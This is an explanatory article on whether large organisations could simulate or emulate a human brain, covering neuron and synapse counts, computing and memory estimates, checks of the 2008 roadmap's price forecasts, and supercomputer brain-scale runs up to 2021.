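# Brain-scale simulation by large organisations: feasibility, power and oversight

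## What is the concern about brain-scale simulation?

A brain-scale simulation is a computer model with roughly as many neurons (nerve cells) and synapses (the junctions between them) as a human brain or its cortex, whether or not it behaves like one. A whole brain emulation is much more demanding because it must reproduce a brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Several research groups have run brain-scale simulations on supercomputers, but nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, set out the standard technical approach to emulation: scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware.

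Neuroscientists mostly want such models for research and medicine. The worry comes from the fact that they are software. Whoever holds a program can copy it, and a working emulation would be a program with the abilities of a person. A state, company or laboratory with a large enough computer might get one before anyone had agreed who may build it or who oversees it. That concern rests on five premises:

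1. Computation can reproduce a brain.
2. The computing needed falls within a large organisation's budget by the 2020s.
3. Such an organisation can obtain the remaining data and knowledge.
4. It can copy the result and run it at will.
5. Owning the result gives it power that existing rules do not check.

The full concern depends on all five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. For illustration, if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

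The technical and political premises also come from different sources. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop deliberately left social and economic consequences aside, though their roadmap notes in passing that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact. The political premises appear in *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours argues that emulations might outperform people because their owners could copy them or run them faster, and that rapid economic growth would likely follow. Minds that neither age nor die could also lock in one set of values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian regime. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that research on governing the technology could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good. The profile does not explain how an owner would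 get from a running emulation to power that no law or rival could check, so the last premise needs a separate argument.

Even copying, which looks like the safest of the five, is limited by hardware. Duplicating a file is easy, but every running copy needs its own processors. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes a basic human-scale model that occupied about 14,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that also run most AI) and ran 120 times slower than real time. At that pace, eight simulated hours take forty days. An organisation with a perfect emulation and one such machine could run only one copy, at that speed.

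The data needed for brain-scale simulation may take longer to obtain than the computers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of a large review of the field, identifies experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but likely a few decades away. If so, a big enough computer in the 2020s would have no human brain emulation to run for a long time. Other forms of AI could also arrive first and change the situation, a condition that 80,000 Hours attaches to its view that emulation is likely this century.

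### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when enough input arrives, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along an output fibre to synapses, where it makes the receiving neurons more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, and this plasticity is how a brain learns.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), about 69 billion of these are in the cerebellum, which has only a tenth of the brain's volume. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, and under a billion are everywhere else. The report gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses (10^14 to 10^15).

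Both totals are less certain than their popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to a single study of four men's brains, with counts from 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the true average for men could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion at the 95% confidence level. A second laboratory used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got 62 to 72 billion, which implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely considered sex, age, brain weight and laboratory error, and found no clear explanation for the gap. Counts for the cortex alone also vary. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individual variation of 100% or more within each.

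Estimates of the number of synapses are even less certain, because nobody counts them across a whole brain. Researchers multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron, which varies with the region, the cortical layer, the person and the counting method. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) uses published values from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron and halves the product, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. For 86 billion neurons, this gives between 43 trillion and 1.3 quadrillion synapses, a thirtyfold range. This range matters more for feasibility than the dispute over the number of neurons, since synapses often account for most of the computing in a large model.

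### What the computing units mean

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest common spiking model takes 4 to 40 FLOP to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. That model treats the neuron as a point with a single voltage that leaks away until enough input triggers a spike. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the channels that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. An estimate of how large a computer is needed is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the neuron model.

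An exascale machine does about 10^18 FLOP/s. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum per second, they would need about four years to match one second of its work. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. These figures are for high-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 binary digits (bits) per number. Operators of AI clusters usually quote speeds for 16-bit numbers, which are much faster to process, so the two kinds of exaFLOP/s figure are not directly comparable.

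Besides computing fast enough, a machine simulating a brain must hold the state of every neuron and synapse in working memory and keep moving that information between chips. Nowinski calculated that recording only which neurons connect to which, at 14 bytes per synapse, would take about 6 petabytes (6 million gigabytes) for 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each. A more compact encoding would take 3.9 petabytes. Neither figure includes each synapse's strength or current activity. The supercomputer El Capitan has a little over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Memory has also grown far more slowly than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues found that El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

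It is not yet clear whether an exascale computer is fast enough to simulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the speed needed range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the simulation requires. The exascale computer El Capitan is more than a thousand times faster than the lowest estimate but more than 500 billion times too slow for the highest.

### Simulation and emulation

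Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing one machine's low-level functions inside another, as when a laptop runs software written for an old games console. They use "simulation" for something that mimics outward results and "emulation" for something that mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

They also define simulation and emulation formally. The brain has a state x that changes according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the states of the two are matched one-to-one,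 so that the model produces its outputs through the same state changes as the brain.

No model of a brain could meet even the weaker definition if it were applied strictly. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the model behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the original might have.

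The first premise depends heavily on there being a "suitable level of description". A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom, because the large-scale behaviour is insensitive to the small-scale details. Turbulent fluids lack this property, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. They accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked it too. In an informal poll, most participants at their workshop expected the right level to lie somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside cells. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

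The concern about power applies whether or not an emulation would be conscious, because an employer or an army would only need it to fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some normally human job. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a more practical criterion, separate from whether the emulation is conscious or is the same person as the original. They think meeting it requires no strong metaphysical assumptions.

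Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a model can fit every page without having any of the writer's memory. Schons goes further and calls large language models "widely successful brain simulation models", a usage that includes very capable systems even if almost nothing inside them resembles a brain.

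### What counts as a minimal emulation

The same team drew up criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" to sort actual models. The project's website has a short version (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, 2025). Schons's guide uses a stricter list, which he offers as his own working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation.

| Feature | Minimal brain emulation | Biologically faithful emulation |
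|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome, down to individual synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Detailed, with several compartments per neuron |
| Timing | Scale of neuronal spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | Not listed | Complete growth and pruning of connections |
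| Chemical modulation | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

The team sets the cut-off for "whole brain" at 90% of neurons in its full report, and at 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume on its website. This difference matters little. The connectome is the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody has one for any mammal. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain.

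A model that meets the minimal list is only a candidate emulation, and how faithfully it matches a real brain must be measured separately. The list also leaves out plasticity. An organisation could therefore own a minimal emulation of a human brain that could not learn a job, because a model without long-term plasticity cannot form new memories.

### Why headlines about simulated brains usually refer to size

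Press reports often use "simulate" in a weaker sense than either definition. EEJournal's *IBM supercomputer used to simulate a typical human brain* reported that IBM had simulated 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, "matching the numbers of the human brain". The synapse count is at the low end of the human range, but the neuron count is about six times too high, and neither figure measures what the model could do.

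Nextgov's *Why We're a Long Way From Computers That Really Work Like the Human Brain* (2013) criticised the press for treating two more announcements as something like replicas of the human brain. One was a large network that scientists from Germany's Jülich research centre had run on the Japanese K computer. The other was IBM's programming language for a new kind of chip.

The pattern continued with a more recent plan at Jülich for the supercomputer JUPITER, which drew the headline *We're about to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer*. The planned model has 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, which is the size of a human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes it as a simulation at the scale of the entire human brain, although the model has less than a quarter of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

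These projects can report their size because that is what they can get right. Modellers have no human connectome, so they fill in the wiring from statistics. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion neurons whose builders estimated connection probabilities between cubes of tissue three millimetres across, each holding about two million neurons. Models with the same number of neurons can also differ greatly in how those neurons are modelled. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* ranks the Blue Brain project's model neurons as more faithful to real cells than those in the simulation by IBM's Dharmendra Modha, and even the best of them omit much of what a living neuron does.

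Full-size models still have scientific value. Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER work, argues that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones, in which case a scaled-down model would miss them. But claims about how a simulation behaves need to be tested by observing its behaviour. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* proposes such a test for a worm with 300 neurons. The simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as the real one would, and keep behaving like a worm over time without its errors accumulating.

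## Why did forecasters expect brain-scale computing by the 2020s?

Forecasts of brain-scale computing combine an estimate of how many operations per second equal a brain with an estimate of how quickly computing gets cheaper. Estimates of the brain's equivalent differ by a factor of a billion or more. The forecast dates differ much less, because forecasters assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every three to six years. At that pace, a thousandfold error about the brain changes the forecast date by only ten to twenty years. In the roadmap they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no need for exact numbers because another factor of ten would add only about five years. This argument works only while prices keep falling that fast.

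### Scaling up from the retina

The lowest estimates are based on the computing power needed to match something the brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its job is fairly well understood, and robot vision programs do something similar.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program of the time took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Grace (2015) converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical relationship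 between the two measures in real computers.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice to scale by volume. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by 1,000 instead of 100,000 and give only 10^12. He had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

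Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips that did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the chess comparison only weakly supports his estimate.

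The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for human-like machines, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and human labour was cheap and plentiful. He thought such machines would make economic sense once the hardware cost about $1,000, which his price curve put in the 2020s.

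The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec about this in an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asking whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. If it depended on the median, Hanson pointed out, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up. The concern about large organisations assumes that the largest computer matters. Moravec's article also notes that robots, unlike animals, can pass on what they learn by copying, which counts against his own cost argument. If a supercomputer produced one artificial worker, that worker could be copied to make many more.

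In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's synapses. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He attributed the gap between the two bounds to redundancy in the brain, where large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. A program could replace the whole pool with something simpler. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also warned that Moore's law, the trend behind those doublings, probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so his upper-bound dates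 extend the trend past the period in which he trusted it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a similar range in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that reproducing the brain's functions would take 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, and that a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality would take at most 10^19. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second by the early 2030s. A computer capable of the personality-level simulation would then cost about $100,000, which even a small company could afford.

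The hardware forecasts in the 1998 papers were fairly accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript. Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s by 2020, within Bostrom's window for the upper bound. Even Moravec's $1,000 machine was nearly on schedule, since a $10,000 AI chip performed about 10^14 FLOP/s in 2020. Bostrom's software forecast was poor. He supposed that neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012, which he called "a wild guess". By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence before 2033 at less than 50%.

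### Why simulating the parts costs so much more

Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. Even the simplest common spiking model takes 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP per neuron per second, excluding synapses. Moravec had in mind an efficient program that does the job of a thousand neurons at once without representing any of them.

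Synapses widen the gap further. The usual shortcut is to count the spikes arriving at synapses and assign a fixed amount of computing to each. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 operations per second. The 2008 roadmap's spiking model has the same number of synapses, but it updates every one of them 1,000 times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived, and each update takes ten operations. The extra updates multiply the computing required by 100 and the extra work per update multiplies it by 10, which brings the total to 10^19 operations per second, a thousand times Merkle's figure.

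Simulating the brain in more biological detail takes much more computing power. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, estimated in 2012 that a very detailed simulation would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and he was counting on computing power doubling every 18 months to reach that level. In a 2018 talk, he estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

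*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the most thorough study of the question, includes both of Markram's figures and Merkle's. Carlsmith wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

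Carlsmith mainly estimates how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance, and arrives at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gives less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and some newer neural-network models of its cells suggest higher requirements than Moravec's. Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), and the brain runs on about 20 watts. From this, Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second.

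A simulation can need more computing than that limit, because the limit applies only to the computing the brain itself can do. The most detailed levels in the roadmap need 10^25 FLOP/s or more to simulate molecular movements, most of which may make no difference to what the person does next.

A brain-based estimate gives an amount of computing that would suffice, but this need not be the minimum or the amount needed to copy the brain's own method. Carlsmith compares the task to planning a bridge after inspecting an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a cleverer builder might manage with fewer.

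This makes 10^15 FLOP/s a poor guide to the computing power that emulation needs. An organisation that only wants a brain's work done can use any program that does it, but emulating a particular person requires reproducing the brain's internal causal workings, and nobody knows which of them can be left out. Carlsmith found that experts often settle this by choosing a default. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that a simplification is safe. With so little evidence, the choice of default largely determines the answer. Carlsmith also cautions that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

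### The 2008 tables

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain, without choosing one as the default. They estimated the processing speed needed for eight of them, leaving out the two coarsest levels and a quantum-level model. For each of the eight, they estimated the number of things to track, the operations per update and the updates per second. They then asked when $1 million would buy enough computing to run each model in real time.

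They used two price trends. In the optimistic one, drawn from supercomputers, processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years. In the cautious one, drawn from ordinary commercial computers, the same growth takes 6.4 years. For a "Manhattan project" spending $1 billion, they subtracted 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates and 19.1 from the commercial-computer dates. The table below gives four of their levels as published, with the subtraction done.

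| Level of detail | FLOP/s | $1 million, supercomputer trend | $1 million, ordinary computers | $1 billion, supercomputer trend | $1 billion, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 | 1997 | 2004 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2022 | 2049 |
| Metabolome (chemicals in cells) | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 2033 | 2068 |

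The electrophysiology level divides each neuron into about 10,000 short compartments and tracks the voltage and channels in each. This level matters most for the concern about large organisations, because a billion-dollar project would reach it in 2022, or in 2049 on the cautious trend. The estimates leave out a simulated body and surroundings, but these would add little. According to the roadmap, a convincing environment for all the senses takes a few hundred teraFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the figure in even the spiking row.

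Several of the roadmap's figures do not match its own working. The spiking row lists 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed total. Carlsmith noticed the same inconsistency. Correcting it moves the $1 million dates to about 2023 and the late 2040s.

A larger problem affects the whole supercomputer column. The roadmap calibrates the supercomputer trend on Roadrunner, an American machine that performed about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. The formula in the appendix is

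FLOP/s per dollar = 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7),

where t is the year. With $1 million to spend, it gives 10^18 FLOP/s in 2026 and 10^22 in 2041. The published dates of 2019 and 2033 come out only with a budget of $100 million. The population row shows the slip most plainly: its date of 2008 has a footnote pointing to Roadrunner itself, which cost a hundred times the stated budget. The dates for ordinary computers do fit their formula at $1 million.

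So $1 billion buys ten times as much computing as the supercomputer column assumes, instead of a thousand times as much, and brings the dates forward by 3.7 years instead of 11.1. A billion-dollar electrophysiological simulation then becomes possible in about 2030 instead of 2022. The uncorrected version also implies that $1 billion would have bought 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008, but at Roadrunner's price it would have bought 10^16.

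The electrophysiology requirement may be ten times too high. The roadmap gives a figure of 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, or a million per second, but then multiplies the 1,000 by 10,000 time steps per second. Using the stated rate per millisecond gives 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^15 compartments. A separate calculation in the roadmap's appendix, with the same number of compartments at 1,200 operations each, gives only 1.2 × 10^18. It seems to use operations per millisecond as if they were operations per second, and multiplying by 1,000 to correct this gives 1.2 × 10^21.

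A 2006 simulation supports a figure in this region. It ran 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene machine, using 11.5 teraFLOP/s of nominal capacity and taking 5,942 seconds to simulate each second of activity. Running it in real time would take about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, or 6 × 10^6 per synapse. Scaling up to the roadmap's 10^11 neurons gives 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and using its 10^15 synapses instead gives 6 × 10^21.

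Bostrom had made a similar extrapolation in 2005 from the Blue Brain project, which planned to run a detailed model of 10,000 neurons on a machine doing 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He estimated that a whole brain at the same level of detail would need 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which corresponds to a million such models, or ten billion neurons. With the 100 billion neurons he had assumed in 1998, the estimate rises to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A range of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s therefore seems reasonable for models with detailed neurons, though all these figures assume that modelling the compartments and channels is enough.

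### How the price forecast fared

The optimistic trend proved far too optimistic for supercomputers. The next table compares three machines with both of the roadmap's price formulas. Roadrunner matches the supercomputer formula by construction. Carlsmith puts Fugaku's cost at about $1 billion, including the development of its technology. For El Capitan, the table uses $600 million, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as typical for a leading supercomputer.

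| Machine | FLOP/s | Approximate cost | FLOP/s per dollar | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner (2008) | 1.0 × 10^15 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^7 | 3.3 × 10^6 |
| Fugaku (2020) | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^8 | 1.8 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^8 |
| El Capitan (2024) | 1.74 × 10^18 | $600 million | 2.9 × 10^9 | 2.2 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^9 |

By 2024 the supercomputer trend was too high by a factor of about 75, or nearly two orders of magnitude. Measured against the roadmap's published dates, with their mistaken budget, the miss is nearly four. (The roadmap uses 2007 dollars. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.)

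From Roadrunner to El Capitan, computing per dollar grew about 280-fold in 16 years, or tenfold every 6.5 years. This is almost exactly the pace in the roadmap's cautious case. The speed of the fastest machine grew more than computing per dollar because governments also paid about six times as much for it.

At El Capitan's price, $1 billion buys about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is enough for the roadmap's spiking model as printed, but the corrected version needs about three times as much, and electrophysiology, at 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s, needs about 300 to 3,000 times as much. If prices kept improving at the 2008–2024 pace, $1 billion would buy enough computing for electrophysiology between about 2040 and 2047. These figures fit the roadmap's overall conclusion, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is enough, much better than they fit its supercomputer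 dates.

Improvement may not continue that long. The roadmap cites a 2004 study of the limits of chip technology, which found that heat would become the main obstacle and that the technology of the time would reach a maximum of between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. The upper end of that range only just reaches the lower estimate for electrophysiology.

AI chips do far more arithmetic per dollar at low precision. The Nvidia V100, which cost $10,000 in 2020, delivered about 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, within a factor of two of the optimistic trend. The comparison favours the chip, since a supercomputer's price also includes networking, the building and other equipment. Sandberg and Bostrom had anticipated a gain of this kind, noting that emulation software might gain several orders of magnitude in performance if it could run on cheap graphics processors.

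The largest AI clusters passed the corrected requirement for a spiking model some time ago. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100 chips, at over 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Judged on arithmetic speed alone, the forecasters were right that the 2020s would bring enough computing for a simple brain-scale model. A model with detailed neurons would need between a few times and a hundred times more computing, and modellers would have to show that 16-bit arithmetic is accurate enough for it.

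### What a human-scale model needs now

The same team has recalculated the requirements for present-day hardware. They estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and a mouse-scale one 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. The human-scale speed matches the figure in the roadmap's spiking row once that row's arithmetic is corrected.

To find the range, they estimated the computation needed for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses the most basic spiking point neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, and repeated use also briefly weakens or strengthens the synapses. Neither model includes long-term learning, chemical modulation or the brain's non-neural cells. The calculations assume 16-bit arithmetic and count only the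 operations in the equations, so a real program would run more slowly.

El Capitan comes close to these figures on paper. Even at its 64-bit speed, it would take only about six seconds per simulated second. Its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would hold the 1 to 3 petabytes needed for the changing state of the neurons and synapses. But Nowinski estimates that a list of which neurons connect to which could take another 4 to 6 petabytes, which could overflow the memory unless the program stored the list more compactly or regenerated it as it ran.

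The harder problem is moving the data. Moravec and Bostrom both assumed that computers would keep having about one byte of memory per operation per second, as they had for decades. Bostrom concluded that speed would be the bottleneck, and the 2008 roadmap also described speed as the more serious problem. El Capitan has about one byte for every 300 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that roughly every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Over a decade, this compounds to about 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory reads and 5-fold for the links between chips.

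Data movement limits brain models more than most programs. A conventional simulation updates every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds. If it reads 1 to 3 petabytes of state at each step, it has to fetch 1 to 3 × 10^19 bytes per second to keep up with a real brain. That is at least one byte for every arithmetic operation. Chips are designed to perform many operations on each byte they fetch, so much of the machine's arithmetic capacity would sit idle. A 2014 study identified the links between processors as a key bottleneck for spiking networks. A 2020 analysis found that memory bandwidth and communication delays limited every type of neuron model it covered, from point neurons to models with many compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and interconnect now limit mammal-scale simulation more than raw processing does.

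An organisation can therefore own hardware capable of 10^19 FLOP/s and still be unable to run a 10^19 FLOP/s brain model in real time. This weakens any argument that predicts the date of brain-scale simulation from a list of the fastest computers. Carlsmith gave the same caveat for his own figures, which assume plenty of memory and bandwidth.

Event-driven software could greatly reduce the computing needed to simulate a brain. Most synapses are quiet most of the time, and an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the computing by a few orders of magnitude, even if the program still updated detailed neurons at every step. The total would then be closer to the estimates that count spikes, such as Merkle's. The saving is smaller in dense, highly active networks, where keeping track of the spikes adds work, and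 few of the programs that run on AI chips support the method well.

The requirement could also rise, because a neuron's branches can process signals before they reach the cell body, and point-neuron models leave this out. Kurzweil's upper estimate allowed 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse to cover such effects, and a 2015 estimate that included computation in the branches came to 10^21 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues think two to five compartments per neuron may be enough in many situations, but highly detailed models could need hundreds, with computing and memory rising roughly in proportion to the number of compartments.

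All of these figures are for running a finished model. Someone first has to adjust the model's parameters until it behaves like a brain, which means running it many times and comparing the results with recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues found the amount of computing this takes too variable to estimate. The nearest comparison is machine learning, where Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about a billion times more computing to train than to classify one picture.

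## What have supercomputers simulated so far?

Two Chinese teams have run models with 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain. Both models use the simplest common type of spiking neuron, and neither can learn. The one with a published speed needs 65 to 119 seconds of computing for each second of simulated brain activity, a ratio known as the real-time factor. Models with more realistic neurons are still thousands of times smaller.

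### How a distributed simulation works

No single processor can hold a network this large, so the software divides the neurons among thousands of them. Each processor stores the state of its own neurons and, usually, the synapses through which they receive input. All the processors then repeat the same cycle for every 0.1 or 1 millisecond of simulated time:

1. Update the neurons. A point neuron's voltage V follows the equation C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I, where I is the incoming current, E is the resting voltage, g is how easily charge leaks away and C is how much charge the cell holds. The program multiplies dV/dt by the length of the time step and adds the result to V. If V has reached a threshold, the neuron spikes and V drops back.
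2. Send each spike to every processor that holds one of the neuron's targets.
3. Look up the synapses of each neuron that spiked. Each synapse makes the current into its target jump by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and the current then fades.

Software can overlap these steps. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a human-scale model at Fudan University in Shanghai that does this. After a GPU updates its neurons, one process sends the spikes to other GPUs while the GPU delivers the spikes between its own neurons. The GPU then has to wait for spikes from the other GPUs, so late messages delay the whole machine.

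Supercomputer networks handle the messages inefficiently because they are tiny and go to many places. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the traffic in a human-scale simulation split into about 295,000 processes. The average message was 357 bytes long and went to about 19,000 other processes. Network links reach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of their capacity. The team's program bundles messages that are heading the same way. Nerve fibres also take time to carry a spike, on average 76 time steps in this model, so the program can send most spikes long before the receiving neurons need them. With these changes, the simulation ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication routines.

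Synapses take up most of the memory. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fitted only 225,000 neurons on each GPU because those neurons had 2.5 billion synapses.

One way round this is to avoid storing the synapses. Feng and colleagues' model draws its synapses at random from known distributions, so the program can regenerate a neuron's targets, strengths and delays from a seed number whenever the neuron spikes. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of its previous level. But regeneration works only for synapses that never change, so an emulation that could learn would have to store at least the changed synapses.

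### From Blue Gene to the K computer

The table lists the main runs by date. The figures for the first five come from Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier work, except the cerebellum's synapse count, which is a calculation explained below.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor | Source of wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale cortex (2009) | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 643 per Hz of average firing | Cat anatomy |
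| IBM Compass (2012) | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 | Macaque anatomy |
| K computer benchmark (2014) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 | Random |
| K computer cortex (2019) | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes | 322 | Distance between neurons |
| K computer cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | About 6 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 416 | Known anatomy |
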